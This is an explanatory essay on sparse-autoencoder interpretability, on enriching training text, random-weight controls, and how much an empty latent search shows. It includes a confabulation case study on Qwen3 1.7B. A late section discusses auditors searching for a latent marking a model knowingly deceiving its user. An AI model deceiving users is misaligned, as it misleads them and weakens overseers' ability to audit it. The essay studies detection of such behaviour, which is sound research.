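Oversampling avoids this problem by keeping the general text and adding more relevant text. Researchers at Anthropic described an early trial in September 2024. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned materials for dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After they added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts was specific to modifying pathogens, and another concerned the spread of viral particles.

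The researchers asked readers to treat this note like informal remarks at a lab meeting. They don't report the proportions of the mix or a comparison with a second run on the original text, so a different random seed could explain some of the new latents. Oversampling also doesn't always help. In Google DeepMind's study of harmful intent, adding the probes' own training prompts brought no significant improvement. Oversampling is still probably the best choice for anyone able to train a general dictionary, because the result can be tested on both kinds of text.

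### Fine-tuning can leave the latents as they were

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing dictionary further on relevant text, takes much less compute than retraining from scratch. A 2024 forum post, *domain specific saes*, compared it with two alternatives on Gemma 2B, using textbook collections of 1 to 10 million tokens each. The alternatives were a new small dictionary trained only on the textbooks and a small dictionary trained to predict the general dictionary's reconstruction error.

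The fine-tuned dictionary and the new small one preserved the model's predictions slightly better. But the fine-tuned latents were active on almost exactly the same texts as before, so their labels would have been the same. The author concludes that fine-tuning made all the old latents slightly more suited to physics instead of producing latents for physics concepts. A search after this kind of fine-tuning would very likely find nothing again, even though the reconstruction had improved.

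The latents trained on the error were rarer in web text and less similar to the old ones. Two people rated samples of latents without knowing which dictionary they came from, and judged those trained on the error more specific to the subject than those from the new small dictionary. The latents trained on the error include ones for the base case of a proof by induction and for natural selection changing how common a gene is. The post covers only one model and a few subjects, and its author calls the conclusions tentative.

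### A second dictionary for the error

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested the same idea on a larger scale. They leave the first dictionary unchanged and train a second one to predict its error e from the activation x. The combined reconstruction is

x ≈ x̂ + ê

where ê is the second dictionary's output. The second dictionary has no constant term, so it adds nothing unless one of its latents is active.

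In the earlier worked example, concept D had the activation (−4, 3) and the reconstruction (0, 3), so the error was (−4, 0). A second dictionary could correct this error with one latent that has the encoder vector (−0.64, 0.48) and the decoder vector (−1, 0). If we ignore the sparsity penalty, this latent has an activity of 4 on D and 0 on the other three texts, which makes it a dedicated latent for D. But its decoder vector represents only the part of D that the first dictionary lost, so its cosine similarity with D's activation is 0.8. If the first dictionary had kept more of D, the similarity would be lower. Running examples is therefore a safer way to search a second dictionary than comparing decoder vectors with a probe.

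In their main experiments, Koriagin and colleagues started with a dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B trained on educational web pages. For each subject, they trained a second dictionary with 1,024 latents on a billion tokens, allowing about 5 of them to be active per token. They compared it with three alternatives that used the same amount of text:

| Method | Chemistry | General text, after chemistry | Russian | General text, after Russian |
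|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 57.1% | 71.9% | 45.5% | 71.9% |
| Second dictionary on the error | 71.6% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| New latents in the old dictionary | 72.6% | 71.4% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| Most-changed latents from a fine-tuned copy | 59.0% | 71.5% | 50.5% | 70.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7% | 44.8% | 82.9% | 51.7% |

The figures are explained variance. Full fine-tuning did best on the new subject but badly damaged the dictionary on general text. With a billion tokens, it evidently changed the latents far more than in the forum post. Adding new latents to the old dictionary worked about as well as using the second dictionary, but activated more latents per token (71 compared with 62 on Russian).

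The researchers also compared five of the new chemistry latents with the most similar latents in the original dictionary. The closest matches for a latent about oxygen in chemistry concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. This suggests the new latents were not copies of old ones.

When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, the second dictionary could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31 percent, and this interference became negligible only after about 200 million. Some of the error also comes from the first dictionary's own mistakes, and a latent that corrects them may be easy to describe without matching any direction the model uses.

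### Finding text about a rare concept

All these methods need relevant text, which may be hard to find for a rare concept. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample and retrieve similar passages from a large general collection. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned a dictionary for Gemma 2B. The experiments took less than 12 hours on four GPUs.

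Retrieving passages by meaning worked better than retrieving them by keyword. Keyword retrieval did reasonably well on more research papers but much worse on physics questions and instructions. Training repeatedly on the original sample similarly improved results on papers and worsened them on instructions. The researchers suggest that the dictionary was learning the structure of the sample instead of its physics. Testing on held-out papers alone would have hidden this.

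To see whether the new dictionaries covered rarer concepts, they checked which words each latent's decoder vector makes the model more likely to output. The dictionary trained on retrieved text covered more of the rare physics words than one trained further on general text. This result may be compatible with the forum post, though the two seem to conflict. In the post, fine-tuning changed the encoder vectors least, and those determine when a latent is active. A latent's decoder vector can shift towards physics words while the latent stays active on the same texts.

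Even within the retrieved text, training favors the most common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the dictionary reconstructs worst:

(1/t) log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tLₙ))/n]

Here Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i. When t is close to 0, this is the average loss, and when t is very large it is close to the largest loss. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth, about a rare concept, has a loss of 5. In ordinary training, the fourth example gets a quarter of the weight. With t = 1, it gets 95 percent.

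Dictionaries trained with a tilted loss covered more rare words, and a language model described their latents more accurately. The latents were also active more broadly, which the researchers describe as higher recall but lower precision. A search that uses a tilted loss will therefore probably find more latents that respond to the concept but are too active elsewhere to meet a strict limit.

### Text written by the model

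Another option is to train the dictionary on text the model generates. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, worried that web text may contain things a model never learned to represent, and that training on it could produce latents that reflect the text more than the model. They had each model generate text from only the start-of-text token, then trained dictionaries on 100 to 150 million tokens of the output. One consumer graphics card was enough for the training.

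A latent counted as fake if it was active more than 10 percent of the time on random sequences of tokens. Dictionaries trained on the models' own text had fewer fake latents for 5 of 7 models, but fake latents were rare in either case. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.42 percent of latents were fake, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 percent when the dictionaries were trained on web text. Probes on the reconstructions were most accurate for dictionaries trained on the models' own text in 12 of 18 comparisons, sometimes by tiny margins. Training on web text usually gave latents that were more consistent across random seeds.

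Free generation is poorly suited to recovering a missing concept, because the generated text will contain few examples of any concept the model seldom writes about. The text may also lack variety. In the sample from Gemma 2B, the opening tokens covered only 0.4 percent of the vocabulary. Free generation is most useful when the developer has not published the pretraining text and a searcher wants general text that suits the model. A searcher could instead ask the model to write about the concept, but that is another form of oversampling.

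### When the text is too narrow

Enriching the text also makes finer distinctions within the concept more common. Earlier, a latent for a weak refinement of a common concept reduced the loss much more than a latent for a strong but rare concept. Once the rare concept is common, latents for its refinements gain the same advantage. A dictionary trained only on text about viruses might have separate latents for viral proteins, vaccine trials and the names of particular viruses. The search would then be empty because the concept was split among latents that each covered too few instances to pass as a latent for viruses.

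A concept can also become so common that it needs no latent. The reconstruction includes a constant vector, c, which costs nothing in the sparsity penalty. Suppose a concept is present with strength a on a share p of tokens, along a direction perpendicular to everything else. The best constant includes pa of that direction, and the average squared error that remains is

p(1 − p)a²

This is the most that a new latent for the concept could remove. It is largest when the concept is present on half the tokens and falls to zero when the concept is present on all of them. For rare concepts, 1 − p is close to 1, so the earlier formula, which omits this factor, is a good approximation. A dictionary trained on a collection entirely about medicine could therefore have latents for many diseases but none for medicine itself.

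Both problems are reasons to keep plenty of general text in the training mix and to include text on related subjects that lacks the concept. Testing several latents together, as in the first search, would show whether the concept had split across them.

### Does the new latent belong to the model?

The main objection to enrichment is that it is circular. Someone who adds many examples of a concept to the training text and then finds a latent for it may have found only a pattern in that text. For example, one of the medical dictionaries has a latent its developers call "lapse", which is active on mentions of mitral valve prolapse and uterine prolapse. It could represent organs slipping out of place or just the letters "lapse". A searcher could test this with descriptions of the condition that avoid the word, and with phrases such as "a lapse of memory".

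The objection is serious because dictionaries can produce clear latents even for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained dictionaries on their activations. A language model described what the latents responded to, then used the descriptions to predict which tokens activated them. In many settings, especially with larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones. They were close to chance only in a control that kept the trained model but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared.

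A random network can do this because its input already has structure. The same word starts with the same vector each time, and random layers preserve much of that information. A sparse autoencoder trained on a random network's activations on virology papers would probably have a latent for the word "virus", though the network has learned nothing about viruses.

Heap and colleagues did find that latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model builds more abstract concepts there. The objection is therefore strongest for early layers and for concepts marked by a particular word. It is weaker for a latent in a later layer that detects deception in many wordings.

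A searcher can test the objection with a random-weights control, which means randomizing the model's weights, running the same enriched text through it, training the same kind of dictionary and repeating the search. Keeping the original word vectors makes the control stricter, since they already contain some information about meaning. If the random model's best latent does just as well, the trained model's latent shows only that the text contains detectable words. The latent is then no evidence that the trained model has the concept, though the model may still have it.

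The comparison needs examples withheld from the dictionary's training, including paraphrases and examples in other formats and perhaps other languages. Suppose the trained model's latent has an F1 of 0.9 on new examples from the enriched collection and 0.85 on paraphrases, while the random model's latent falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The trained model must then have computed something beyond the presence of particular words.

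Testing whether the model also uses what the latent represents requires an intervention. The searcher removes the latent's contribution from the activation, leaves everything else in place (including the reconstruction error), and checks whether behavior that should depend on the concept changes. Muhamed and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender to predict the profession. They then removed the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy was 76.0 percent with general dictionaries and 88.5 percent with dictionaries fine-tuned on text retrieved from just five biographies. The advantage nearly disappeared when they retrained the classifier after removing the latents (89.0 and 89.5 percent).

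Interventions also need to be compared with a random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B whose decoder vectors stayed fixed at random values, so that training could change only when each latent was active. They tested whether changing latents could alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. The random dictionaries scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary ones. When the vectors could move slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, the scores matched those of ordinary dictionaries. That limit still lets a vector turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. But even the fully fixed vectors scored fairly high, so a successful intervention is weak evidence until the searcher has tried the same intervention with a random dictionary.

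### Reading a second empty search

If the search of the enriched dictionary also finds nothing, the searcher first has to check that enrichment could have produced a latent for the concept. Brief fine-tuning may not be enough, because it can leave the latents almost unchanged. The best check is to apply the same procedure to comparison concepts that a probe can read from the activations, that were about as rare in the original text, and that had no latent in the original dictionary.

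Suppose that only 10 percent of represented concepts this rare have a dedicated latent in the original dictionary. The first search would then find nothing 90 percent of the time even if the model represents the concept, so an empty result is almost no evidence that the representation is missing. If 8 of 10 comparison concepts gain a latent after enrichment, a second search would miss a similar represented concept only about 20 percent of the time. A second empty result is therefore much stronger evidence against the model having such a representation. The estimate is rough because, with only ten comparison concepts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

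Enrichment removes rarity as an explanation, but not the others. Some types of autoencoder miss even common features, as in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, so another type of encoder and another seed are worth trying. The searcher should also remeasure how much of the difference between texts with and without the concept falls in the reconstruction error. If the share is still large, the new dictionary has failed too, and the second empty search adds little to the first. If the share has dropped to nearly zero, the dictionary now has the information but splits it among several latents, perhaps because the text was too narrow or because the model builds the concept from simpler ones.

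## Deciding what an empty search is evidence of

After all these checks, the searcher still has to decide what the result shows about the model. The argument that the model lacks the concept has three premises:

1. If the model represented the concept, this dictionary would probably have a dedicated latent for it.
2. If the dictionary had a dedicated latent, this search would probably find it.
3. The search found none.

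How strongly these premises support the conclusion depends on what "probably" means in the first two. If it means 90 percent in both, a search for a represented concept still has a 19 percent chance of coming up empty.

### Would the dictionary have a latent?

The studies of rare concepts, training text and reconstruction error all found concepts that the model represents but that have no latent. Theory doesn't guarantee in general that a represented concept will have one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a dictionary may fail to recover the intended concepts even if each is a direction and the model stores them in superposition. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two conditions for recovery that may not hold. The dictionary's vectors must not be too similar to one another, and the encoder must be able to identify which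 of them are present. The usual one-step encoder is probably too simple to do this, even with the right dictionary.

If two features always occur together in the training data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). For example, if lies and villains always appeared together in the training text, one latent for lying villains would reconstruct the activations as well as separate latents for lies and villains.

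In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat concepts as hidden causes of activations and show that different sets of concepts can explain the same activations equally well. In their simplest example, the only possible activations are u and v, and each occurs half the time. There could be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Or concept a could be present three quarters of the time, producing u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data, so collecting more activations could not show whether b exists.

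Splitting puts abstract concepts at particular risk of having no latent of their own. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the model's behavior may depend on the general category.

### Would the search find it?

To measure how often a search finds a latent that exists, a searcher can pick 50 latents at random, have someone else write new examples of what each responds to, and run the usual search on those examples. If the search recovers 35 of the 50, it finds about 70 percent of the latents that exist. This estimate will be somewhat too high for a concept whose examples are harder to write.

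The searcher should also weigh the best latent's score, which "the search found none" leaves out. Suppose the threshold is an F1 of 0.75 and the best latent scored 0.70. If scores just below the threshold are six times as common for concepts the model represents as for those it doesn't, this result is evidence that the model represents the concept, even though the search was officially empty.

### The likelihood ratio

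Let h be the chance that the search reports a dedicated latent if the model represents the concept, and f the chance that it reports one if the model doesn't. By Bayes' rule, an empty search changes the odds that the model represents the concept as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − h)/(1 − f)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The value of h is the coverage multiplied by the chance that the search finds a latent that exists. Suppose the odds are even beforehand, f is 5 percent, and the search never misses a latent, so that h equals the coverage:

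| Coverage | Chance of an empty search if the model represents the concept | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterward that the model represents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 60% | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |

The middle row roughly matches the London boroughs, about 60 percent of which had latents in the largest Claude dictionary. In the last row, the search provides effectively no evidence.

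Even in the first row, an empty search is weaker evidence if the search can miss latents. If it finds only 70 percent of the latents that exist, h falls from 95 to 66.5 percent, and the final probability rises from 5 to 26 percent.

With 60 percent coverage, a hit would be much more informative than an empty search. A hit would multiply the odds by 12 (0.60/0.05) and raise the probability to 92 percent, while an empty search only divides the odds by about 2.4. Whenever a hit would count in favor of a hypothesis, an empty search has to count against it, though perhaps only slightly. The saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is therefore not quite right.

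The false-hit rate needs an estimate too. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that among thousands of candidate latents, many will correlate with any given target by chance. If each of 32,768 latents independently had a one in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold, at least one would pass 28 percent of the time. At one in a million, the figure would be 3 percent. Repeating the search with shuffled labels shows how often chance alone produces a hit, but not how often a latent passes because it responds to something that merely accompanies the concept.

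The odds before a search are often not even. If a model's behavior or a well-controlled probe already makes it 90 percent likely that the model represents the concept, an empty search with 60 percent coverage lowers that probability only to 79 percent. An empty search with 95 percent coverage would lower it to 32 percent.

Searching several dictionaries helps if they fail independently. Three independent empty searches, each with 60 percent coverage, would lower an even chance that the model represents the concept to 7 percent. But training a dictionary with a new random seed doesn't make a rare concept more common in the training text. If rarity keeps the concept out of all three dictionaries, the second and third searches add no evidence, and the probability stays at 30 percent, where the first search left it.

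### Eddington's net

The case with 5 percent coverage is an example of a selection effect, in which the method of observation determines what an observer can see. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington illustrated this with a well-known story, reproduced on MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics. A fish scientist casts a net, examines the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. When an onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller ones that the net can't catch, the scientist replies that anything the net can't catch isn't fish.

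Suppose one hypothesis is that every sea creature is at least two inches long, and another is that half of them are smaller. If the net can't hold small creatures, any ten it catches will be large under both hypotheses, so the catch is no evidence for either. If the net caught all sizes equally well, the chance of catching ten large creatures would be only 1 in 1,024 under the second hypothesis, so the same catch would be strong evidence that small creatures are rare or don't exist.

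Eddington used the story to make a point about physics, in which the net stands for our senses and intellectual equipment. The scientist in the story accuses the onlooker of claiming knowledge that no observation could verify. Someone who doubts an empty dictionary search can answer this charge better than the onlooker can, because probes and behavior provide evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary.

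In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, the philosopher Brewer disputes the view that the significance of missing evidence depends only on how strongly one expected to find it. Researchers who study the distant past often treat missing evidence as significant even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer argues that this is reasonable because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. An empty search can be useful in this way whatever the autoencoder's coverage, for example by prompting someone to check the training text. This gives a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't make it more probable that the model lacks the concept.

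### Estimating coverage

The comparison concepts used to judge a second search after retraining can also be used to estimate h. They should match the target concept in both kind and frequency. The share of them for which the search finds a dedicated latent estimates h directly, since failures of either the dictionary or the search lower it.

The searcher must choose these concepts without looking at the dictionary. If the searcher picks them from the latents' labels, nearly all of them will have latents, because choosing this way leaves out most concepts that lack one.

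A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of h. If 12 of 20 comparison concepts have a latent, the estimate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 percent. With even odds beforehand and a 5 percent false-hit rate, the final probability could range from 17 to 40 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that h is at least 95 percent, a searcher would need to test 59 comparison concepts and find a latent for every one.

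A more serious objection is that the right comparison class is unsettled. The results for chemical elements showed that a concept's frequency matters. The kind of concept matters too, since Zhang and colleagues seldom found a matching feature for first letters, although these are very common.

The frequency of an element or a borough can be measured by counting its name in text. "Deceiving the user" has no such word to count, and it belongs to several classes of concept. It is a kind of lying, which is common in fiction, and also something an assistant does in a conversation, like correcting a user, which is rare in general text. Suppose 80 percent of concepts in the first class had latents and 10 percent of those in the second did, and that a search found any latent that existed. If there was an even chance beforehand that the model represented the concept, an empty search would lower it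 to 17 percent using the rate for the first class and 47 percent using the rate for the second.

No formula determines which comparison class is right. The searcher can narrow the choice by matching whatever is known to affect coverage, such as how abstract the concept is, how much its wording varies, and whether it is tied to one token or a long passage. For example, concrete nouns are a poor comparison for an abstract concept because they have fixed names and are less likely to split into narrower latents. If reasonable classes still give different estimates, an accurate report includes the whole range.

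### A search for confabulation

These checks apply to a published null result in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026). Kazei put 784 factual questions to the chat version of Qwen3 1.7B. Many were about events after the model's training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations, meaning plausible answers that the model makes up and does not recognize as wrong.

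Kazei then searched the 32,768 latents of a *Qwen-Scope* dictionary for ones that distinguished these groups. The search used the last layer and the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer.

For refusals, it found a group of latents related to hedging, apology and official language. One of them, latent 2191, promotes the word "As", which usually begins the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023..."). Adding enough of this latent's vector changed the first token to a typical refusal opening on all 30 wrong-answer questions tested, but only about 30 percent of the full answers became refusals.

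The search for a confabulation latent found only latents for topics, phrasing and formatting. The one that best separated wrong answers from correct ones responds to words about awards. It was active on 22 percent of wrong answers and 1 percent of correct ones, mostly because the model did badly on questions about film awards.

Finding the refusal latents shows that the procedure can work at this layer and token. But refusal is easier to detect than confabulation, because the last layer is close to the output and nearly all the refusals began with the same words, whereas a made-up answer can begin with any name. A stricter search, which allowed a latent to be active on at most 1 percent of other examples, would probably have found no refusal latents either. Latent 2191 was active on every refusal but also on 49 percent of wrong answers, and the latent that best separated the two groups was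 active on 82 percent of refusals and 12 percent of wrong answers.

The dictionary was also a poor fit for the chat model. Its developers trained it on the base model, and it explained only 50 percent of the variance in the chat model's activations for these questions. A marker of confabulation could be in the unexplained half. An earlier check had given 82 percent, but it used activations from the wrong layer.

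Kazei's probes are better evidence than the dictionary search. At the last token of the prompt, a probe predicting whether the answer would be correct was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier using only the question and its category. On obscure questions about earlier events, the probe was 2.5 points worse. By contrast, a probe that separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers beat the best such classifier by 7.4 points.

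These results suggest that, before answering these questions, Qwen3 1.7B had little linear information about whether its answer would be wrong. It seems to have some in other cases, since the same method gave an advantage of 9.6 points on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 points on TriviaQA and 25 on another collection. Label noise may also have hidden a signal in the main test, since an automated check of 400 reference answers flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous.

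The definition of confabulation is another reason to expect a null result. If the model doesn't represent an answer as wrong, there may be nothing for a feature to mark. As Kazei points out, whether an answer is correct is a relation between the answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation. The prior odds of finding a confabulation feature should therefore probably be lower than even, for reasons unrelated to the dictionary.

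The study supports the conclusion that no single latent in this dictionary marks confabulation at the last layer just before the answer. Its probes also support the claim that Qwen3 1.7B has little linear information at that token about whether its answers to these questions will be correct. The probes don't cover the tokens of the answer itself, where other work cited by Kazei found information about truthfulness to be concentrated. Kazei proposes that the model attempts an answer by default and confabulates when it lacks the fact, with no special internal state. The null result is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish it, and Kazei accepts that "absence of a dictionary feature is not absence of signal."

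### Deception and the model's own states

Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary and reports that a model has no latent for deceiving its user. The confabulation result doesn't support this claim, because a model that deceives someone must in some sense represent that what it says is false. The auditor's own search is probably weak evidence too.

An assistant seldom knowingly misleads the user, even in collections of real conversations. Many dictionaries are also trained on text that contains plenty of lies but few told by an assistant. Such a dictionary may have a latent for characters who lie in stories, and a chat model might or might not use the same direction when it deceives a user.

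Both reasons lower the chance of finding a latent if the model does represent deceiving its user, but they don't change the chance of an empty search if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio therefore moves toward 1, which makes an empty search weaker evidence. Suppose the search would succeed for 50 percent of comparable concepts in a dictionary trained on chats, but only 10 percent in one trained on web pages. If the probability that the model represents the concept started at 50 percent, an empty search would lower it to 34 percent with the first dictionary and 49 percent with the second. Training on chats would help, but the concept would still be rare in them.

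The auditor may also lack the right examples. The auditor can instruct the model to lie, but lying on instruction may differ from deceiving a user unprompted. Marks describes a related case in which it may be hard to find data that separates telling people what they believe is correct from telling them what the model believes is correct. Without such data, neither a probe nor a ranking of latents has a reliable target. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise often in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

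A search for latents that represent the model's own states, such as distress, is harder still. The searcher wants a latent that is active when the model is in the state and inactive when it reads about someone else in that state. But there is no agreed way to tell when, or whether, a model is distressed. If none of the prompts put the model in the state, the search would be empty even if the dictionary had a perfect latent for it. The training text also describes human feelings far more often than an assistant's, and one latent may cover both. An empty search here therefore provides almost no evidence. Uncertainty about facts is easier to study, because a searcher can compare a candidate latent's activation with how often the model's answers are right.

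### What dictionaries are good for

How much to expect from an empty search also depends on what dictionaries are for, which researchers disagree about. Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a concept is the input from those in which it is the output. Dictionaries have mostly done worse than simpler methods when the concept is the input, as in detecting a named concept in text or steering a model toward one. The concept is the output when researchers want to find out which concepts predict that people will click on a headline, or how a model writes a rhyming couplet. In the couplet case, researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model had begun the line that ends in that word.

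Peng and colleagues explain why unreliable latents do less harm in discovery. Once researchers have used a latent to find a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and test the idea without the latent, so a latent that misses some instances can still lead to a correct discovery. An empty search has no such second step, so its result still depends on the dictionary, which may have missed the concept.

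One view is that the most important problems involve known concepts. An auditor who wants to know whether a model deceives its users has such a problem. Discovering unknown concepts can still help by revealing bad behavior that nobody had thought to look for, but it can't show that the resulting list of behaviors is complete.

Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model. Marks describes this plan, called enumerative safety, which depends on interpretability that covers everything in the model and matches its computation very accurately. An empty search could show by itself that a model lacks a concept only if interpretability came close to that standard. If the search has a 5 percent false-hit rate, lowering the probability that the concept is present from 50 percent to 1 percent would require a hit rate h of at least 99 percent.

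No current dictionary comes with evidence that it covers all of the model's features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that developers choose a dictionary's width without knowing how many features the model has. A low share of dead latents shows that the dictionary is using its capacity, but not how many of the model's features it includes.

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results on harmful intent, one participant took a more modest view, comparing sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which group similar data but don't necessarily find the true categories. Marks largely agreed and had never expected more of them. Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. Marks expects only about 35 percent of interpretability's value to come from discovering problems that nobody anticipated,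 and more to come from overseeing model behavior that no data can isolate.

The clustering view fits the evidence best, given how much dictionaries change with the seed, the width and the training text. Under this view, an empty search can still be real evidence if the method has a high measured success rate on concepts of the same kind, even if it isn't guaranteed to find every concept. Without a measured rate, a null result is hard to interpret.

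### Reporting a null result

A report of an empty search should describe the search in enough detail for others to repeat it. To support any conclusion about the model, it should also give:

- a claim limited to what the searcher tested, such as "no single latent in this dictionary passed this threshold at this layer and these tokens"
- the share of comparison concepts for which the same search found a latent, how many there were, how the searcher chose them, and the confidence interval
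- the false-hit rate, measured with shuffled labels and with concepts that the model is unlikely to represent
- the concept's estimated frequency in the dictionary's training text, and whether that text included the kind of situation in which the concept arises
- the explained variance on the concept's own examples, and how much of the difference between texts with and without the concept falls in the reconstruction error
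- the scores of probes on the activation, the reconstruction and the error
- the probability that the model represents the concept, before and after the search, for each reasonable comparison class
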